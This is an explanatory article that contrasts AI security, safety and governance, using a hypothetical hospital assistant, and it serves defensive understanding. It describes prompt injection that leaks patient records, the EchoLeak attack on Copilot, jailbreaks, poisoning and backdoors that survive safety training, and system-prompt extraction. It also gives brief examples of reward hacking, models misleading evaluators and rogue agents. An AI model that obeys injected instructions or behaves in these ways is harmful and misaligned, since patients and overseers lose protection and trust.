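# How AI Security, AI Safety and AI Governance Differ, and Why They Are Separate Work

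## Three kinds of failure in one AI system

AI security, AI safety and AI governance are three fields concerned with how artificial intelligence systems go wrong, and a single product can need all three. AI security is the work of protecting an AI system, its data and its powers from attackers. AI safety is the work of preventing the system from harming people or the world. AI governance covers the rules, roles, decisions and checks that determine how people may build and use AI, and who is accountable for the result.

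Suppose a hospital puts an assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Patients use the assistant to book appointments and get basic advice, such as how much of a painkiller to take or how urgently they need a doctor. It also reads the hospital's incoming email and can open patient records. These abilities make it an agent, meaning an AI model that uses tools to take actions over several steps. An agent does this "with little to no human oversight", according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

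### Six ways for the assistant to fail

**Wrong dosage advice.** A patient asks whether 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day is all right, and the assistant answers yes, without any attack on the system. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports this answer from GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, to a real question on Reddit. The model had checked the daily total of 4,000 mg but missed the 1,000 mg limit for a single dose. Across 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, the eight models tested approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the dosing rules forbid. Most of those models were small or old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's best systems. A more durable finding is that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they approve forbidden doses. Two models had accuracies of 53.0% and 54.3%, but the first approved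 14.0% of the forbidden doses and the second 48.2%, a difference that a hospital would miss if it compared them on accuracy alone.

**Worse triage for one group.** The assistant rates women as less urgent than men with the same symptoms. This is bias, meaning systematically worse or unfair results for some groups of people. Patients can't detect it because each sees only one rating. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested for it by building written cases from emergency visits to a Boston hospital, swapping the patient's gender and first name, and running both versions through five models. Across 9,346 such pairs, the swap changed the urgency rating in 9.9% to 43.8% of cases, depending on the model. In three of the models, the changes favoured women and men about equally often. But DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash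 showed a weaker tendency in the same direction.

It was hard to predict which fixes would work. Removing name, age and gender from the input cut Gemini's rate of changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, but asking the models to reason step by step lowered all five models' agreement with human triage. Traits other than gender can also affect a model's recommendations. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a test in which Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, keeping the medical facts constant and varying the patient's social details. The models recommended a mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients.

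**Records leaked through an email.** Someone sends the hospital an email with a hidden instruction to find a patient's record and send it to an outside address. The assistant reads the email as part of its job. The model receives the hospital's instructions and the email as one run of text. It can't reliably tell which words carry authority, and it follows the stranger's instruction. Hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's, is called prompt injection. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration against Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses. Injected text got the assistant to produce a link that sent the chat history to the attacker's server when a user clicked it.

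**Altered reference data.** The hospital gives the assistant a table of drug limits to prevent dosage mistakes. Kousar and colleagues found that a sheet of drug facts raises accuracy, but can also make models fail to detect that a question lacks a vital detail. Someone with access to the table then doubles one of the limits. The patient gets the same bad advice as before, but this time the model used the table correctly and the table was wrong, so retraining the model will not help.

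Accidents and attacks also require different protective tools. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental damage. But an attacker can change the message and compute a new checksum to match, so the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key. A hospital that had guarded its drug table only against accidents would therefore have no protection against someone who altered it deliberately.

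**An outage.** An attacker's machines send the assistant thousands of requests a minute, and patients can no longer book. The harm is the loss of service; no records leak and no advice is wrong. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Huang, 2024), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists the usual remedies, which are spare machines and ways to spread the load between them. If the requests came from real patients on a Monday in flu season, the screen would look the same and much of the repair would be the same. But without an attacker, it would be a reliability problem. Reliability means doing the intended task correctly and consistently under expected conditions.

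**Nobody approved the launch.** A small team switched the assistant on as a trial, and it stayed on. No doctor signed off on the advice. Nobody decided that the assistant should be able to open records, and a patient with a complaint finds that every office says another is responsible. The software may be working perfectly, but accountability is missing because no named person or body must explain the decision and bear its consequences.

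Sorted by field, the six failures look like this:

| Failure | Field | Who would notice | What would fix it | What would count as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dosage advice | Safety | Pharmacists, or testers with a set of dosing questions | A better model, a fixed dose calculator, handover to a pharmacist | Very few forbidden doses approved, and a question back when details are missing |
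| Worse triage for one group | Safety | An auditor who compares matched cases | Less personal detail in the input, then a new test | The same rating for the same symptoms |
| Records leaked through an email | Security | Staff who watch outgoing data | Narrower access to records, human approval before anything leaves | Attackers who keep trying get nothing out |
| Altered reference data | Security | Staff who check the table against a protected copy | Restoring the table, limiting who can edit it | No unauthorised change goes undetected |
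| Outage from a flood of requests | Security | Everyone, at once | Limits on requests, spare capacity | Patients can book during an attack |
| Unapproved launch | Governance | An auditor, a regulator or a patient with a complaint | A named owner, an approval step, the power to switch the assistant off | The hospital can show who decided, on what evidence, and who answers |

The leak, the altered table and the outage each violate one of the three classic aims of security: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters anything without permission) and availability (the system works when people need it).

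The table sorts failures by cause. If it sorted them by victim, most of the rows would merge, since a leaked record and a wrong dose both harm a patient. Sorting by cause helps the hospital know whom to call. A pharmacist who can spot a bad dose has no special skill at finding an intruder, and neither a pharmacist nor a security specialist can appoint the person who is accountable for the launch.

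The governance row is the hardest to separate from the others. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) points out that many accidents happen even when everything in a system works as intended, which is why safety engineers study both the machine and the organisation around it. On that view, a missing approval step is itself a safety hazard. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, give a reason to keep governance and safety somewhat separate. They write that accountability can help prevent harm, but its main aim is justice for the people a system has harmed. By that reasoning, the hospital would owe the patient an answer even if giving one prevented no harm.

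### Attackers, abusers and wayward systems

Security work starts from an adversary, a person or group trying to make a system fail or to exploit it. A threat model is a statement of what needs protection, from whom, and what that adversary can do. For the email leak, it might be that patient records need protection from an outsider who can send the hospital any message but has no password. If the adversary were instead a disgruntled employee who can edit the drug table, different defences would matter.

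The adversary may also be the user. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. A patient who gets advice on a lethal dose by posing as a doctor has jailbroken the model. In prompt injection, by contrast, an outsider typically plants the instruction, and the user is among the victims.

Malicious use, in which a person uses a working AI system to harm others, is a wider category than either. Someone could ask the hospital assistant for a polite letter about an unpaid bill, then send it to a thousand pensioners with a false account number. Nobody has broken into anything or tricked the model into doing something it would normally refuse, so it is unclear who should deal with the problem.

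Misalignment is when a model pursues something other than what its developers or users intended, and it can happen without anyone meaning harm. If the hospital told the assistant to shorten the waiting list and it discouraged sick people from booking, the list would shrink, but the hospital would get the opposite of what it wanted. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot that achieves a mess-free room by disabling its own vision. The wrong dose is a different kind of failure, because the model was doing the right task but did it badly. Writers define misalignment differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves the term for systems that knowingly act against their developers' intent, while Bengio and colleagues require only a tendency to act in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms.

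### Separate origins

The three fields are separate partly for historical reasons. Computer security is the easiest to date. *Perspectives on Trusted Computer Systems* (Ware, 1988) dates the concept to 1967 in the United States. Computers had begun to serve many users at once, so one person's secrets were on the same machine as another person's program. *Computer Security Discourse at RAND, SDC, and NSA (1958-1970)* (2016) traces the field to two of these time-sharing systems, one of them at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service. Security work therefore assumed from the start that someone might be trying to break in.

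AI safety has two largely separate origins. One is safety engineering, which Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the discipline, defines as "the management of hazards" (quoted in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, 2025). Its lessons tend to come from disasters. The other is the fear that a future system at least as capable as people might escape human control. According to Lin and colleagues, the term "AI safety" took shape around this fear from the mid-2000s. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei and colleagues, brought the term closer to existing technology. It dealt with accidents in machine learning and treated security as a neighbouring field.

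Governance has no comparable founding moment. It grew out of law, risk management and public policy, and much of it is older than AI. It can miss risks that the people writing the rules overlook, as happened with medical devices. Qi and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration already required device makers to manage safety risks, yet had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make them consider cybersecurity. Congress made this a legal requirement in 2022.

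### One term, several meanings

People in these fields use the names inconsistently, "AI safety" most of all. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, from February 2025, reports that experts agree that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, while some take AI safety to mean reliable operation and others include deepfakes, biased decisions and jailbreaks. That same month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but this did not clarify the terms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini identify three ideas of AI safety: work to prevent any harm from AI, work to prevent catastrophes from future systems, and a branch of safety engineering. They favour the broadest.

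Which field each of the hospital's failures belongs to depends on how the fields are defined. Bengio and colleagues count a system as safe if it is unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", so the fake bills would be a safety matter under their definition. Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent, while Qi and colleagues separate them by whether the outside world or the system itself needs protection. *Security-First AI* (2025) places accountability under safety, which would make the unapproved launch a safety matter too.

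Biased triage is the most disputed case. It harms patients, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that people often treat work on bias as marginal to AI safety or outside it. Bengio and colleagues' report covered bias in its 2025 edition but not in its 2026 edition. Researchers who study bias mostly belong to a separate community, AI ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that 95.4% of the papers in its sample did not engage with the other field.

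Translation adds to the difficulty. Qi and colleagues point out that Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have a single word for both safety and security, and American negotiators on nuclear weapons had to spell out which one they meant. Even in English, when a minister or a company promises "AI safety", listeners have to ask which harms the speaker means and whether they include harms caused by attackers.

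The hospital and anyone else who has to hire people and set budgets for this work therefore need to know where the boundaries between security, safety and governance lie, and whether the work should be divided along them.

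## AI security: protecting the system from attackers

A security specialist securing the hospital's assistant will want to know what is worth protecting, who might attack it and where it is weak. The things worth protecting, called assets, include the patient records, the drug table and the assistant's ability to send email. The attacker could be a thief, a vandal or an angry former employee. A weakness is whatever lets the attacker reach an asset. In the email leak, the weakness was that the model could not distinguish the hospital's instructions from a stranger's.

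The AI Exchange is a guide to AI security run by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free guidance on securing software. Its opening part, *AI Security Overview*, defines security as "preventing unauthorized access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification, or destruction", and counts manipulating a model's behaviour as a kind of modification. Because the definition covers only unauthorized acts, it includes a patient opening someone else's record without the hospital's permission, but not a model approving a dangerous dose when nobody has tampered with it.

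The system that needs protection is larger than the model. According to OWASP, a hospital that rents a model run by a supplier must still secure its own prompts, the documents the model looks up, the permissions of the model's tools and the use of its output. If the hospital downloads a model and runs it in-house, it also has to check that the file is genuine. If it trains one, it is responsible for the training data too.

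### Confidentiality, integrity and availability in generative AI

Unlike a database, a language model cannot check a person's permissions before it releases what it has learnt, so an attacker can sometimes get secrets out of it by asking. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes models that memorise parts of their training data and repeat them word for word, including email addresses and phone numbers. When researchers gave a model one sentence of a New York Times article, it produced further fragments of the text. Sometimes the attacker only needs to know whether a person's record was in the training data. If a hospital had trained a model on its cancer patients, for example, confirming that someone's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

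The best-understood protection for training data is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training. It guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where the developer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so the model reveals almost nothing about any individual. But small values of ε make models less accurate, and Vassilev and colleagues note that people often choose large ones. The US Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for its 2020 release, which permits a factor of more than 300 million. The real protection is probably much better than this worst-case figure. Auditors measure it by planting fake records in the training data and trying to extract them.

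Differential privacy does not protect the model's own secrets. The most valuable of these are the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. A thief might copy the file that contains them, or try to reconstruct the model from its answers to carefully chosen questions. The second method can't produce an exact copy, but researchers have used it to work out parts of the internal structure of commercial language models. Anyone who has the weights can study the model privately and prepare stronger attacks on it.

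Developers also want to protect the system prompt, the hidden instructions for how a model should behave in a particular product. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a small set of fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some models. OWASP now tells developers to assume that users can discover anything in a system prompt, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to OWASP's newest list. A system prompt is therefore not a safe place for a password. User conversations are also at risk, since researchers have shown that injected text can make a chatbot persuade its user to reveal their name, then pass the name to the attacker.

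Attacks on integrity can begin before the model exists. Developers collect training text from huge numbers of web pages, and an attacker who controls some of those pages can plant material there, which is called data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears in the input, and then does what the attacker wants. A model with a backdoor can pass every ordinary test, because the testers don't know the phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which backdoors survived further training, including training meant to make the model safer.

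Prompt injection compromises integrity later, while the model is in use. It resembles SQL injection, an old database flaw in which text that a stranger typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending commands and data to the database separately. Nobody has found an equivalent for language models, which take in both as one stream of text. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, told the software security company ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed like a flaw careful developers could mostly avoid. He now considers it unavoidable.

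Attackers also break guardrails, which are the training, filters and rules meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or taking harmful actions. A jailbreak gets past them with words alone. Someone who controls the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing. Adding a second model to check the first one's output helps, but attackers can fool the checker too, and both models may fail on the same inputs.

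Availability is the most familiar of the three aims, since attackers have been flooding websites with requests for decades. They may not need so many requests to disrupt a language model. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that inject a short instruction into the model's input, telling it to do a long, pointless task or not to use its search tool. Either instruction keeps users from getting what they came for, even though the system is still running.

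Attacks on availability can also be financial, because every answer from a generative AI system costs money to compute. Eilon Cohen of the security company Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a single request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. An attacker can therefore run up a large bill with a few cheap messages. Limiting the number of requests won't stop this, so Cohen recommends budgets for each user, limits on the number of steps an agent may take, and automatic cut-offs. These measures also help contain the bill when an agent gets stuck in a loop with no attacker involved.

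### How agents widen the field

Agent misuse occurs when an outsider uses an agent's tools, or the permissions its owner gave it, for purposes the owner did not authorise. The hijacked agent then takes wrong actions, whereas a hijacked chatbot only makes wrong statements.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives the example of an assistant that summarises a person's email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer has installed a plugin that can also send them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The attacker never logs in or learns a password, and the mail server accepts the messages because they come from a program authorised to send mail for the account's owner.

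Security specialists have long addressed this kind of problem with least privilege, which means giving every person and program only the permissions the job requires. If the email assistant could read but not send email, the attacker's instructions might still fool the model, but it could not forward anything. Sancho (2026) argues in *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* that as agents become more capable, what they can reach matters more than what they know. The title puts the problem under AI safety, but the article's remedies, such as least privilege and dividing a network into separate parts, come from security.

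Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that an agent needs enough freedom to find and repair its own weaknesses, and that tighter permissions may leave the system less secure. That could be true of an agent nobody has hijacked, but an attacker who hijacked it would have the same freedom, and a permission is easier to check than a model's behaviour. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth makes this point in the same article, saying that the owner has "turned a breach into a log entry" if a fooled agent can open one record instead of the whole database.

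Agents can also make an attack last longer and spread further. Many of them store notes between sessions, and a malicious instruction that gets into those notes can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Agents that exchange messages can receive forged ones. Vassilev and colleagues describe a computer worm written in ordinary language. A malicious email makes an assistant send similar emails to everyone in its owner's address book, and the recipients' assistants then read them.

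### EchoLeak

Researchers found a serious example in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents to answer an employee's questions. An outsider with no account could use the flaw, known as EchoLeak, to steal company data by sending one email, without anyone at the company clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that the attack chained together several techniques to get past Microsoft's defences, including the filter meant to detect injected instructions.

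The attack depended on what Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three, and so does the hospital's assistant, which opens patient records, reads incoming email and can send messages. Removing any one would prevent this kind of theft but make the assistant less useful.

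The security firm Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by the time it became public that June, and customers didn't have to do anything. EchoLeak showed that outsiders could have stolen data from a widely used product, but there was no evidence that anyone had used it maliciously, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025).

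The Copilot leak was purely a security failure. It involved an asset (the company's data), an adversary (the sender) and a weakness (Copilot did not keep outside text separate from trusted instructions). Copilot could have answered every employee's question accurately and fairly while leaking data, so tests of accuracy or bias would not have found the problem. The flaw's official severity score was 9.3 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), an entry in a database of software flaws, rates the effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none.

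That breakdown is based on what the attacker could get. A breakdown by method would put integrity first, because the attack worked by changing which instructions the model followed. A company can use the first kind to decide how urgent a flaw is, and engineers can use the second to identify what to repair.

### NIST's taxonomy and the problem of misuse

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by both goal and method. They also record the stage of the system's life at which an attack takes place, how much the attacker knows, and what the attacker can control. For generative AI they list four kinds of control:

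| What the attacker controls | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Some of the training data | Poisoning and backdoors |
| Questions sent to the model | Jailbreaks, and extraction of prompts, data or parts of the model |
| Material the model reads, such as a web page or email | Prompt injection by an outsider |
| The model itself | Hidden backdoors, or removal of its refusals |

This helps the hospital write a threat model. A stranger can question the assistant through the website or send it email, so the hospital has to plan for attacks through both routes. If the hospital rents the model, it must rely on the supplier to protect the training data and weights.

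The goals in NIST's taxonomy include the three classic aims, with "privacy" in place of confidentiality. For generative AI, NIST adds a fourth, misuse enablement, which means deliberately getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot to get advice on a lethal dose may leave the owner's secrets, data and service untouched. The attack fits poorly under the other three goals because the possible victim is someone outside the system.

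NIST's category is narrower than malicious use because it depends on whether someone got around a restriction, not on the harm it causes. The fraudster who used the hospital's assistant to write a letter about an unpaid bill did not get around any restriction, so this was not an attack in NIST's terms. If the hospital had blocked letters that ask for money and the fraudster had tricked the assistant into writing the same letter anyway, that would have been an attack.

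Security staff can defend a restriction once it exists, but someone else has to decide what the model should refuse. Vassilev and colleagues leave that decision to developers. They classify the ways of getting around restrictions but don't say which uses are harmful.

### The OWASP lists

NIST's taxonomy is based on an extensive review of the research, though NIST presents it as a starting point and not a complete list. OWASP's two lists are shorter and more practical, and each names ten risks that developers should deal with first. One list covers applications in which a language model is one component, and its third edition appeared in August 2026. The other, from December 2025, covers agents, in which the model acts for itself with tools and a memory.

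OWASP doesn't sort its entries by the three classic aims, but most of them fit:

| Main aim at risk | Language-model applications (2026) | Agents (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sensitive information disclosure; hidden context exposure | |
| Integrity | Supply chain; data and model poisoning | Goal hijack; supply chain; memory and context poisoning |
| Availability | Unbounded consumption | |
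| More than one | Prompt injection; vector and embedding weaknesses; improper output handling | Tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse; unexpected code execution; insecure communication between agents |
| Poor fit | Excessive agency; misinformation | Cascading failures; human-agent trust exploitation; rogue agents |

Hidden context is the system prompt and anything else the model receives that the user can't see. Vectors and embeddings are the numerical index that an application searches to find relevant documents. Improper output handling means that other software acts on a model's output without checking it. No entry in the agent list is mainly about secrets or outages. Most concern someone gaining control of what the agent does, which can then let an attacker steal data or stop a service. For example, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025)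 lists EchoLeak under goal hijack, although it resulted in a leak.

The five entries in the bottom row are a poor fit because they don't require an adversary. Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third in 2026, means an application has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes how damage can follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated" output. Only manipulated output involves an attacker. An assistant that can delete files might delete the wrong ones because of a trick or a misunderstanding, and in both cases the simplest remedy is to remove its ability to delete files.

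Writers disagree about what rogue agents are. Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate them with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and give the example of a Replit coding agent that went wrong without an attacker. But the *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes them as "compromised or malicious" agents that behave like hostile insiders. That wording makes the problem look like one for security staff. An agent that misunderstood its task would need a different kind of investigation, because no intruder would be involved.

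Trust exploitation is similarly ambiguous. Attackers can use an agent's confident manner to get a harmful action approved, but an agent that is mistaken may sound just as confident. Cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through a network of agents, can start with sabotage or an ordinary error.

Misinformation is the clearest case of a safety problem on a security list, because it can occur without an attack and still leave the security team to deal with the result. OWASP uses the term for false or misleading output that is believable enough to affect a decision or trigger an action. The wrong paracetamol advice would qualify. OWASP justifies including it on the grounds that other software now acts on what models produce. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that reports a nonexistent critical flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for.

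The 2026 edition provides some evidence of how common such failures are. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For this one, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, and gave the practitioners' vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation, which they ranked near the bottom, would have been near the top by that measure.

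OWASP explains the low count of prompt injections by saying that companies work hard to prevent them, so few successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if attackers rarely tried. The high count for misinformation also needs some caution. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP took its incidents partly from a database of harms caused by AI, where false answers are bound to be common. Even so, the gap is large, and Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reasonably suggests that people who work in security look for attackers and give less attention to failures that don't involve one. Mend.io, which sells security software, also calls those failures the most expensive, but OWASP's data can't support that because they cover only how often failures happen.

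### What a secure system can still get wrong

Suppose the hospital takes every measure against attackers on both lists. No record leaks, nobody alters the drug table or the model, and the assistant is always available, so all three classic aims are met. The assistant could still harm patients by approving two 2,000 mg doses of paracetamol, or by rating women as less urgent than men with the same symptoms.

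In the security sense, a system has integrity if nobody has tampered with it, even if its outputs are wrong. A model that learnt a bias from its training data, and that the hospital tested and installed in the normal way, therefore still has integrity. Checking that it is identical to the approved version would confirm that the bias is still there. Vassilev and colleagues also acknowledge that design flaws can make a system inaccurate without any adversary, and they put such flaws outside the scope of their taxonomy.

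Making a system more secure can make its answers worse. Vassilev and colleagues report that models optimised to withstand attacks may be less accurate and less fair, and that there are also trade-offs between privacy and fairness. They recommend looking for Pareto improvements, which improve a system in one respect without making it worse in another. Once there are none left, any further gain in security makes the system worse in some other respect, and in most cases no calculation can determine the right balance. The hospital would have to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection against attackers, and its security team can't make that decision alone.

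### Is safety a part of security?

Some people use "security" as the name for all of this work. The security researcher Joseph Thacker proposed it as the "overarching term" in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023). Thacker placed alignment ("Prevent AI from killing us") and safety under it, using "safety" to mean preventing a model from saying harmful things, such as racist remarks or instructions for making bombs. Thacker also proposed new names for narrower kinds of security work, including application security for flaws in AI products and model security for theft and poisoning.

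Thacker's reasons are practical. Students can't look up a subject if they don't know its name, job applicants can't tell what a post involves, and people argue because they use the same word for different things. These are good reasons to have clear names, but they don't show that "security" should be the broadest term. Under this scheme, an employer advertising for an "AI security" specialist might want someone to test a chatbot for racism or someone to stop thieves from copying a model. Thacker needs the new, narrower terms partly because the broad one no longer distinguishes these two jobs. The scheme also has no obvious place for the wrong dose, which is neither an attack nor the kind of harmful statement Thacker describes.

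A better argument for the broad view comes from what security organisations already do. OWASP's charter for the project behind the two lists commits it to "security and safety risks" and mentions reducing bias, although OWASP's AI Exchange defines security by unauthorised acts. Security and safety work also share tools. Narrow permissions, spending limits and human approval for irreversible actions all reduce the damage from an agent, whether an attacker has fooled it or it has made a mistake. A company that already has a security team could reasonably ask that team to set up these controls.

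But those tools only limit what a bad output can do, and don't make the output right. A permission can stop the hospital's assistant from changing a prescription, but if its job is to advise patients about doses, someone who understands doses has to check the advice. Security practitioners ranked misinformation low in OWASP's vote, which is another reason to doubt that safety would do well as a branch of security.

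## AI safety: preventing harm from the system

A safety specialist at the hospital would start with the people the assistant could hurt, such as the patient who takes too much paracetamol, the woman whose chest pain the assistant rates as routine, and the sick man it discourages from booking an appointment. Safety work protects the world outside the system from harm the system could cause. This can lead safety and security staff to disagree. If the assistant starts giving dangerous advice, the safety specialist may want to switch it off at once, causing the kind of outage that security staff work to prevent.

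Lin and colleagues define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings are uncertain. By that definition, the fake bills are not a safety matter, because the fraudster meant harm. Many people who work on AI safety would say they are. The disagreement comes from three different uses of the word "safety".

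### Three meanings of "safety"

The oldest meaning of safety comes from engineers who build aircraft, power stations and medical devices. To them, a system is safe if the risk of accidental harm is acceptably low for a stated use, where risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. They establish this through hazard analysis. For the hospital, one hazard is that a patient takes a toxic dose. Engineers would list what could lead to it, such as a missed single-dose limit, a typing error in the question or an out-of-date drug table. They would estimate how often each might happen, then add protections, such as a fixed dose calculator, until the remaining risk was acceptable. If the hospital later let the assistant advise on children's doses, the engineers would have to repeat the analysis, because the first one covered only adults.

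Khlaaf and Myers West defend this meaning in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper for the AI Now Institute, an American policy research group. They point to standards that quantify acceptable risk. The strictest of four levels allows a protective function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the loosest allows one failure in ten.

Many researchers at AI companies instead use "safety" to mean that a capable model does what people intend. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* traces this use to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky argues that any such machine built with current methods would be uncontrollable and cause human extinction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned the concern into five technical problems: avoiding harmful side effects,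 preventing reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task), supervising work that people can't fully check, exploring safely while learning, and coping with conditions unlike those in training.

A model can become misaligned without outside interference. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

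A model that does what people intend can still be unsafe. Suppose the hospital tells the assistant to keep conversations short and not ask about other medicines. The assistant obeys, and a patient takes a dangerous combination of drugs. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment concerns a system's requirements, meaning what its makers want from it, and should not count as part of safety. Distinguishing the two is sound, but excluding alignment from safety goes too far, because a model that pursues the wrong goal is also a hazard. A hazard analysis of the assistant would be incomplete if it ignored the chance that the assistant might turn sick people away to shorten the waiting list.

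Governments and international bodies tend to use "AI safety" most broadly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable answers and loss of human control. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, and can arise even when it works well and nobody misuses it. For example, one study found that writers' monthly earnings on an online job platform had fallen by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT came out.

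Even that report dropped privacy, copyright and environmental effects from its 2026 edition, along with bias. The edition covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives the date of that panel's preliminary report as 1 July 2026. The omission of bias was therefore a division of labour, and doesn't mean that the report treats bias as unrelated to safety.

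Whether an incident at the hospital counts as a safety problem depends on which meaning its staff use:

| What happens | Engineering | Alignment | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant approves a toxic dose by mistake | Yes | Doubtful, since it was doing the right task badly | Yes |
| It discourages sick patients in order to shorten the waiting list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It keeps conversations short, as instructed, and misses a dangerous drug combination | Yes | No | Yes |
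| A fraudster uses it to write fake bills | No | Doubtful, since it did what its user wanted but not what the hospital wanted | Yes |
| It works so well that receptionists lose their jobs | No | No | Yes |

### Measuring reliability

Tests of AI agents usually measure the share of tasks an agent completes, which doesn't show whether it would complete the same tasks again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked a fuller set of questions, taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power: whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it copes with reworded requests and broken tools, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and how bad its failures are. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times and did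 not include attacks.

Their score for consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent performs well. If the hospital's assistant approved 2,000 mg of paracetamol every time, it would be perfectly consistent. But staff could find and block that fault more easily than one that appeared in two conversations out of five.

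Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of models, but consistency improved little. Most models recovered well when the researchers made tools fail, yet some did noticeably worse when the request was reworded. These problems can occur without an attacker. Even with a model's deliberate randomness turned off, its answers can vary with the load on the server, which changes how the computer groups and rounds its calculations.

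*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the gap can be in newer models between solving a task once and solving it every time. The researchers gave seven models 100 programming tasks written by practising engineers, with five attempts at each. The best two had similar average scores, 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.7% for GPT-6 Astra. Opus fully solved 47 tasks at least once but only 9 on all five attempts, while GPT-6 Astra fully solved 36 at least once and 15 on all five. The researchers chose tasks that current models find hard, so both models would probably do better on ordinary work.

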